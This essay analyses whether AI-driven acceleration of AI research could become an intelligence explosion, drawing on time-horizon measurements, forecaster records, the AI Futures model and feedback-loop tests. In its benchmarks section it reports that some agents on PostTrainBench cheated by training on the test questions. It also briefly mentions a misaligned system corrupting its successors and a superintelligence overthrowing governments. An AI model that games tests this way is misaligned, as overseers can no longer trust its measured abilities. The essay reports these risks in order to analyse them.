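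In November 2026, people had actual measurements to argue about. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at that company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026) then argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The measurement can't show whether the acceleration will compound, so the extrapolation depends on an assumption about the shape of the growth curve.

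In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) interprets the same evidence more carefully, as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner but only a moderate reason to expect an explosion afterwards. The speed-up is evidence against the view that scarce compute already makes extra research labour nearly useless. But compute could still become the bottleneck later, and many of the new algorithms may work only because training runs keep getting bigger.

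### The choice of measure

So far A has been "some measure of ability", but the choice of measure matters. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) makes the general point that growth that looks explosive on one scale may look ordinary on another, and that there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

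Whether growth is faster than exponential therefore depends partly on the units. Whether growth is singular, meaning that it goes to infinity by a certain date, depends on them less, because if A goes to infinity by that date, so does log A. Ord finds this somewhat reassuring, but the argument doesn't hold when one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't.

An AI agent's time horizon can shoot up to infinity while its failure rate falls steadily. Suppose an agent has a constant 7% rate of failure for every hour that a task would take a person. Its time horizon at 50% success is then about 10 hours. If engineers reduce the failure rate by one percentage point a month, the horizon is 14 hours after two months, 23 after four, 69 after six and infinite after seven. On a graph of the time horizon, this would look like an intelligence explosion. Physicists had a similar problem with black holes,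 where an infinity in the equations at the event horizon turned out to come from the choice of coordinates.

The agent might still be poor at everything outside the test. METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software and research tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time-horizon results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff judged none of them useful. Designing useful evaluations takes a kind of judgment that is a large part of AI research, so a self-improvement loop could stall without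 it even as the time horizon kept rising.

Even within software, equal steps on the time-horizon scale are not equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that half-hour tasks are barely more difficult than two-minute ones. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A system that improved at a steady rate would seem to speed up between two minutes and 30, then slow down.

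The measurements are also noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The trend is more certain than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But detecting acceleration requires measuring how the doubling time is changing, which takes more data than measuring the doubling time itself.

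### Ceilings and phases

In practice, something will stop the growth, and Ord thinks this may happen in two stages. While people do the research, ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. The first stage of the slowdown comes when the generation time reaches its floor, and growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than before. In the second stage, ability approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens.

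Data collected only while the generation time was falling might closely fit a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The curve could be useful for a while, but that date would be meaningless because the generation time would reach its floor first.

Growth might continue until it reaches the limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments to learn about the world, loses games in which the other side has too great an advantage, and can't predict a chaotic system far ahead. But growth could stop much lower, at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or at a flaw in the system that began the process. Ord objects to the habit of assuming that an explosion would end in a perfectly rational being, since two explosions might end at very different levels.

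Training data could be another limit, since people cannot supply data above the human level. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that this would slow an explosion but argues that it would not stop one, because AI can already make data of better than human quality. Ord suggests that performance may level off on tasks where computers cannot check the answers.

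A ceiling on ability is as hard to detect in advance as a singularity. In the simplest model of growth with a limit, the growth rate falls linearly as ability rises, reaching zero at the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, ability could still rise a hundredfold, but its growth would be only 1% slower than with no ceiling, a difference that none of today's measures could detect.

### A tenfold speed-up

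Ord stresses that none of this makes the transition safe. If AI simply made research ten times faster, the curve would keep its shape, but a decade of progress would happen every year. A company six months behind the leader would be behind by what used to be five years of progress. Safety research and regulation would have less time to catch up. A jump of several years' progress between one model and the next could also skip the weaker systems whose failures might have served as warnings. And a single misaligned system that helped to design its successor could corrupt all the later ones. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, he judges an explosion unlikely but credible, and treats these dangers as serious even if the acceleration is temporary.

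The argument of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise doesn't depend on a singularity. The paper warns that such rapid progress would force people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another, for example about new weapons or AI-enabled dictatorship.

For most practical purposes, estimating near-term improvement is more useful than testing for singular growth. A government needs to know how much AI will improve over the next year or two, and present growth rates provide some evidence about that. Whether growth is singular matters more when somebody extends a curve to predict a date for superintelligence, because the date depends on how short the generation time can get and how high the ceiling is.

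It also matters for choosing rules. The restrictions Ord lists include enforced pauses at certain levels of ability and limits on how much ability may increase per month. A law requiring three months between generations would make singular growth impossible, but computers in Solomonoff's example would still become 16 times faster every year. A limit on monthly gains would address the danger more directly, but regulators would first have to agree on what to measure.

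## How have forecasters handled this period?

Far more forecasters have tried to predict when AGI will arrive than what will happen afterward. On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,900 people have predicted when someone will announce the first general AI system. The site's questions about the world five years after AGI have each drawn between 14 and 168 forecasters.

### A date that keeps moving

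The Metaculus median changed a lot in a short time. The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* (If Anyone Builds It), and the later ones come from copies of *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020).

| Forecast made in | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2049 | 28 |
| 2022 | 2037 | 15 |
| 2023 | 2033 | 10 |
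| Early 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
| Autumn 2025 | June 2033 | about 8 |
| 2026 | November 2030 | about 4 |

If forecasters were using all the evidence they had, nobody could have predicted which way the median would move next. The long fall until early 2025 suggests they were reacting too slowly. The rise later that year is mildly reassuring on this point, though it also shows that it takes little to move the date by three years.

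Other groups give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the institute's demanding definition, a commercial system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition may explain some, but probably not all, of the 20-year gap with Metaculus.

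Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress most. Experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

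Forecasters' worst misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem until about 2054. A year later, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. But most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that they were right. So even if forecasters underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, that does not show that they underestimate its effects on the world.

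### Questions about what comes after

Metaculus asks how long it will take to get from a weak form of AGI to superintelligence. The median of 357 forecasters is 28 months, and the middle half of the distribution runs from about eight months to nearly ten years. The questions set five years after AGI are about outcomes such as economic growth (a median of 7.4% a year, from 35 forecasters) and human extinction (1%, from 168). The extinction figure is hard to take seriously as a forecast, because nobody who predicted extinction could be rewarded for being right. The five-year questions also skip the transition itself, since a forecaster can answer them without any view of how fast AI research goes in between.

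*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of questions that the Forecasting Research Institute designed in late 2025 to investigate the mechanism of an intelligence explosion. The questions addressed that mechanism only indirectly, through topics such as hiring at technology companies, data centre construction, and scores on a hard programming benchmark. The median expert expected AI to reach 33% on that benchmark by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed.

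The most direct attempt is METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study of eight experts and ten superforecasters. The experts were chosen for experience in technical research or in forecasting AI. METR asked for the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast. This would count as happening if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Because the two years must end before 2029, a speed-up that began only in 2028 would have to be about fivefold to count.

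The experts gave this a median of 20%, and the superforecasters 8%. METR then asked what they would forecast if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Many already expected AI to beat people at day-long research tasks by 2027, so seeing it do that would have changed their forecasts little.

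The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Telling them to assume a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

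The medians could easily shift because there were so few participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR calls the results suggestive and wanted to look into the disagreement before running a larger survey. The pilot did identify a measurement that would bring the two groups closer on whether AI research will speed up, but nothing comparable for what happens next. On this evidence, it is fair to say that forecasters have neglected the aftermath of AGI, though clearly not its arrival date.

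### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to an interview and spoke to the 25 who accepted, in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

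They largely agreed about how AI would come to develop AI on its own. Seventeen described AI first becoming very good at coding, then taking over parts of the research, and finally running whole research projects by itself. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their predictions diverged after the point where AI develops AI on its own. One company researcher compared that point to an event horizon and said, "I just, like, can't see what it looks like", which is close to what Vinge wrote in 1993.

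Most of the researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while the academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Many in both groups thought that having good ideas, or telling good ones from bad, would be harder to automate than carrying ideas out. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected recursive self-improvement, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often limited compute.

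It is hard to say which side is better informed. Company researchers have watched progress from the inside, and one said that the objections people raised years ago had turned out to be false. But believers are also more likely to join these companies, whose investors reward bold claims. Academics face the opposite pressure. One interviewee said that anyone who raises the subject risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The sample can't be used to estimate how common each view is. Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so the participants had probably thought about the subject much more than most AI researchers have.

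### A scenario as a forecast

Some forecasters write the transition out as a story. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional company whose AI systems automate coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. The team drew on trends, war games and comments from experts. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and repeated the process. Later they added a second, more hopeful ending.

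Unlike naming a date, writing a scenario in order makes its authors decide at each step what companies and governments would do next, given what has already happened in the story. Readers can also check each step against events. But a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, a tradeoff that Eli Lifland, one of the authors, acknowledges in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If a scenario needs ten independent developments and each has an 80% chance, the whole story has a chance of about 11%.

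The title of *AI 2027* also misled people. In November 2025, *AI 2027* gained a note that 2027 had been its authors' most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Someone can consider 2027 the most likely year and still think AGI will probably come after it. Scott Alexander, a co-author, had suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

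In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the quantities they had predicted in AI 2027 were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that China had not consolidated its AI projects as they had described, and that the leading American companies were less secure and AI had gained less public attention than in the scenario.

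An average like this depends heavily on which measures it includes. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift, the gain in people's output from using AI, was only 17% of what the scenario had for that date, and that benchmarks and data centres were raising the average. One of the authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario, and Todd's comparison supports this. The authors forecast $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning roughly $65 billion. But they had overestimated uplift, which is the measure closest to the feedback loop. Part of the shortfall arose because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting level of uplift.

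All of this grading covers the period before AI takes over the research. The chapters in which it does are set in 2027, so nobody has been able to grade them.

### From a story to a model

The same group, now called the AI Futures Project, also forecasts with a mathematical model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the future into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, it automates research taste, the judgment about which experiments are worth running. In the third, an intelligence explosion may follow. The first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

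The first version relied on METR's time horizons to estimate when this milestone would arrive. The group came to distrust the method because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The August version also extrapolates coding uplift, which it weights most heavily, and the leading company's revenue.

The uplift calculation can be done by hand. It uses u, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. The group assumes that u − 1, the part of the speed that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central guesses in August were that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a u of 20. On those guesses, u − 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

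The forecast date depends heavily on the starting value of u. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on today's value, based on a METR study with known selection problems. From that starting point, u − 1 has to double almost nine times, and the date moves to the spring of 2030. Anthropic's own staff estimated a fourfold speed-up, which would make the date earlier. The full model adds the effects of automation, staff and compute, but its results still depend on the uncertain current value of u.

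The group's dates have moved both later and earlier. While they were writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. By the end of 2025, the median for an automated coder was late 2029. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it up to mid-2028, and it hardly changed in August.

Then METR published its finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the estimate as 1.9 times, based on an internal index of benchmarks. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. It also judged that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this.

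*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) counts 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, and so estimates that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive in the group.

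To update their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues kept the model and discarded the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for AI surpassing the best human AI researchers is February 2027. This method is reasonable if the model is sound. But METR's estimate was very unlikely under the model, so the model may be wrong, and in that case the few simulations that matched are a poor guide to what comes next. They looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

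### Forecasts at the end of 2026

METR's assessment led other people to revise their forecasts too. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) abandoned his earlier view that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He gives AI's rapid progress in fields with checkable answers as a main reason. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) recorded a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has long argued for later dates.

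Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, gave the starkest warning. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he sees a 50% chance that pressing ahead as fast as possible ends disastrously, and that he wants to pause work on frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with the direction of these revisions but argues that some people are overreacting.

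These forecasts are about different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones working without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
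| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best people at AI research | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

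Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than their dates suggest. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median is 2040, 13 years later. They both gave a probability for only one event. One put it at about 20% and the other at over 50%, and both agreed that this was not a huge difference.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step from one row of the table to another. METR measured how much AI is speeding up AI research, but people who expect a long wait mostly doubt that an excellent AI researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts in every other field, where data may be slow to collect. The assessment of Anthropic contains no evidence about that. The logic seems right to me, and the objection applies to Patel's revision as much as to the AI Futures Project's.

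### Why skill is hard to show

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Accurate short-term forecasts therefore don't show who is right about the transition, because both groups can agree on next year's benchmark scores while disagreeing about whether systems that achieve them will lead to automated research.

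Seeing whether the explosion happens before 2029 would only partly settle whose view is right. If someone trusts Erdil and Kokotajlo equally, and we treat Kokotajlo's forecast as exactly 50%, an explosion before 2029 would raise their confidence in Kokotajlo's view from 50% to 71% under Bayes' rule. If there is no explosion by then, their confidence in Erdil's view would rise from 50% to 62%. The transition happens only once, so it can't provide the hundreds of such tests that a weather forecaster gets each year.

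It may also be unclear whether a forecast has come true. Mowshowitz lists six things that people mean by "timelines", from the first system with a given ability to the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply a definition precise enough to test before putting the chance at about 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute has its own panel vote on whether a forecast has come true. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they can't be tested if governments or companies slow it down, as the group now urges.

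Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks, because they learn from the same few sources. Several researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed pointed to METR's time horizons as the measure to watch. Much of November's revision stems from one METR report about one company. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of estimating when an automated coder will arrive gave nearly the same answer in August, but he had guessed the inputs to all three and had partly deferred to colleagues on the doubling time of uplift.

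AI systems have meanwhile become good forecasters themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an update to its benchmark of AI forecasting, reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. In some tests, AI systems have already slightly outperformed people.

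These tests are weak evidence because they used questions about past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews one in which an AI system narrowly beat the human crowd on 177 old Metaculus questions, but only after a statistical adjustment that the researchers did not apply to the crowd. Faulty dates in the search results may also have let the system read articles written after the event. In another test, an AI system narrowly beat the median superforecaster on resolved questions from the institute's benchmark. The review treats such results as inconclusive and recommends live tournaments, which Metaculus already runs for bots. Live tournaments keep the answers from leaking, but only questions that resolve within months can give early results. Even if a bot did very well on those questions, that would be little reason to prefer its date for superintelligence to Erdil's or Kokotajlo's.

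## What evidence would signal that the threshold is near?

Researchers can judge whether self-sustaining acceleration is close by extrapolating a date, as forecasters do, or by trying to measure the feedback loop itself. Cunningham and colleagues prefer measurement, and think that tracking the loop's strength is arguably the most important empirical work on the question. Their test would show whether AI is close to accelerating its own development today, but it can't rule out a change in the loop at higher levels of ability.

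### Three factors

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If 1% more fertiliser raises a harvest by 0.4%, the elasticity is 0.4. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes.

A feedback loop is a chain that ends where it began. Cunningham and colleagues divide this one into three links:

1. How much algorithmic efficiency rises, in the long run, when research effort rises by 1%. This is r, the returns to research effort.
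2. How much research effort rises when AI systems become 1% more capable.
3. How much more capable AI systems become when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

If the three numbers multiply to more than 1, each gain in efficiency leads to a larger one, so progress accelerates without more people or chips. Under full automation, if the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to efficiency, the second and third numbers multiply to 1 and the test reduces to the familiar condition that r is above 1. Unlike that condition, the new test also works while people still do much of the research.

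Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third factor at 6.5, which means doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. With r at 1, research effort must double each time efficiency does, or the loop will fade. That works out to roughly 15% more research productivity per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

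The estimate of the actual gain starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To pass the test on average over that period, the gain would have had to be almost twelvefold.

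The 9% is probably too high, since Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their speed-up, and labour is only one input to research. If experiments matter as much as labour, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, which is about 4% a point. But both figures are averages, and the test depends on the latest point. If one of the two doublings in that fourfold gain came with the last four points, each of those points added more than 15% to labour.

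Cotra has since argued for a much larger uplift, working backwards from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute has kept growing at its old rate, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty. Algorithmic research needs both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that range, or four to nine times. The easy ideas are also running out faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly guesses that the uplift is now tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

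By the same formula, a rise from fourfold to twelvefold would pass the test if the models gained fewer than about seven ECI points in the meantime, or fewer than four if experiments matter as much as labour. Both multiples are self-reported, and the two surveys may not be comparable. Still, the September conclusion that the loop is too weak now looks less secure.

### Missing inputs

The verdict also depends on which estimate of efficiency growth is used. The tripling comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only a model's initial training. Another estimate cited in the same paper covers all algorithmic improvements and is tenfold a year. Using that figure would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, which a 9% gain would already pass.

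Counting the compute that companies use to run AI agents on research could raise the threshold. This compute is part of research effort, and some of it grew 100-fold at OpenAI, but Cunningham and colleagues leave it out because they don't know its share of the research budget. If it were a tenth, growth on that scale would nearly double the growth of research effort and raise the threshold to roughly 27%.

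They suggest that the second factor can also be found by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by a measure of how much a better AI researcher is worth compared with more AI researchers. Older studies imply a value of 0.15 to 0.3 for that measure. At 0.3, a company would pass the test only if it spent at least half its research budget on running AI systems, and at 0.15 no share would be enough. Even the 9% gain would require a share of about 30% to 60%, though Cunningham and colleagues guess the share is still low. Either the engineers' survey result is too high, or the older studies don't apply to today's agents.

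Companies could settle much of this by publishing how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. There is no public estimate of spending on running AI systems. Even with these figures, the calculation would still assume that better algorithms are interchangeable with more compute, which Gundlach's experiments contradict, and that people, AI systems and experiments all contribute to a single quantity of effort. Chan and colleagues also think gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite this same calculation, so their view is not independent evidence.

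### Acceleration that misleads

Even when AI progress really is accelerating, people can misjudge what is coming. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at optimising training code, and at other work that computers can check, such as mathematics, while hardly improving at managing a hospital. They think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration.

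Faster gains on coding and mathematics benchmarks don't show that AI is about to transform everything else, and the self-improvement loop could be strong even while the economy changes little. METR's assessment of Anthropic can't separate narrow acceleration from broad acceleration, because its headline estimate covers well-specified tasks. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at a less well-specified task, scoring philosophical arguments, in METR's November tests. Narrow progress might still lead to broader progress, for example if an AI system trying to raise its benchmark scores found a way to learn from far fewer examples.

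A temporary burst of growth that stalls on a process AI can't improve can also look like the start of an explosion. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper makes training 1.8 times as efficient. Making it ten times cheaper again raises the total gain only to 1.98 times, and no further improvement can push it past 2. Someone who measured progress during the first improvement would see a sharp acceleration, and could discover the limit only by checking which parts of the process were improving.

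In one METR experiment, agents reached something like this limit when they tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists and researchers compete to train quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. If agents also kept making progress on problems like this as spending rose, that would be a better warning than another record on a benchmark with a fixed set of questions.

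### The reproduction number

In epidemiology, an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment into a successor, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. (This σ is not the elasticity of substitution.) With a at 3, σ at 2 and half of the gain surviving, R is 0.75 and improvements fade. If the company gets better at using what its AI systems produce, so that 80% survives, R rises to 1.2 without the AI getting smarter.

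This is nearly the same test as Cunningham and colleagues', since both compare the gain from feedback with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Theirs has the advantage of some data, whereas Burtsev chose values for illustration. But Burtsev also explains why the speed of progress is a poor guide to whether the threshold is near.

Hiring people and buying chips can make progress fast while R stays below 1. In one simulation, R never reaches 1, yet AI's help still brings AGI forward by 2.7 years and superintelligence by 22. Progress can also be slow after R passes 1, because an improvement has to go through a whole development cycle before it can produce the next one. However much research a company does, a small gain can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle. If R has just risen to 1.1 and a cycle takes six months, that gain needs at least 3.6 years to double, so a company could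 cross the threshold long before anyone noticed progress speeding up.

Testing companies one at a time could also miss that the threshold has been crossed. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.8 from its own improvements and gains 0.3 from the other company's, through published papers or staff who change jobs. Neither would sustain acceleration alone, but together they would, with an R of 1.1.

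### What public benchmarks show

METR's time horizons are the best-known public evidence, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures them. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the time people needed, and uses it to calculate the time horizon.

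Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it had too few long tasks and had timed people on too few of them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and it had timed people on only five of those (METR, 2026). Even after November's update, Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

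The time horizon also depends on the reliability required. According to *METR Benchmarking*, which summarises METR's risk report of May 2026, the best public models had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only an hour and a half at 80%. METR judged it likely that the companies' internal models had reached at least 16 hours at 50% and three to four hours at 80%. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes as illegitimate. The 80% figure seems more relevant to self-improvement, since a project that required five such tasks in a row would succeed only about a third of the time unless someone caught the errors.

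An agent's failures tend to cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. People would have to keep doing the tasks on which an agent always fails, and those tasks could limit the whole self-improvement loop even as the agent's average success rate improved.

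PostTrainBench, a benchmark that Rank and colleagues published in March 2026, comes closer to testing the loop itself. It covers post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small raw model, one powerful chip and ten hours to train the model for a given test. The best agent's models averaged 23%, while the developers' own trained versions of the same models averaged 51%. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions. Those agents are now several generations old, so the gap matters less than how quickly it closes. But ten hours on one chip is far less computing than a company's training run uses, and an agent could score well by repeating known methods, so a high score wouldn't show that AI can find new ones.

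### Benchmarks and real work

Passing a benchmark is also easier than doing useful work. SWE-bench gives AI systems real problems from open-source software projects and runs automatic tests on their solutions. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether project maintainers would accept the code changes that passed. They rejected half, for poor code quality or for ignoring the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). In Burtsev's terms, χ was much lower than the benchmark score suggested.

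In early 2025, METR measured AI's effect on people's work directly in a controlled trial. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time. If Anthropic's engineers misjudged their own speed-up in the same proportion, the fourfold gain was about 2.7-fold, or 6% per ECI point.

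That trial tested tools now long out of date, and newer trials are harder to run. Developers who benefit most from AI have the least reason to join a study in which they must sometimes work without it, so the estimates come out too low. The METR study behind Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 has this kind of selection problem. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points to another method, which uses transcripts of coding agents' work to estimate the time saved. In May, technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. These self-reported gains are clearly rising, but nobody has checked them against a trial of current tools, and METR's trial from early 2025 found a slowdown.

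### What companies could measure

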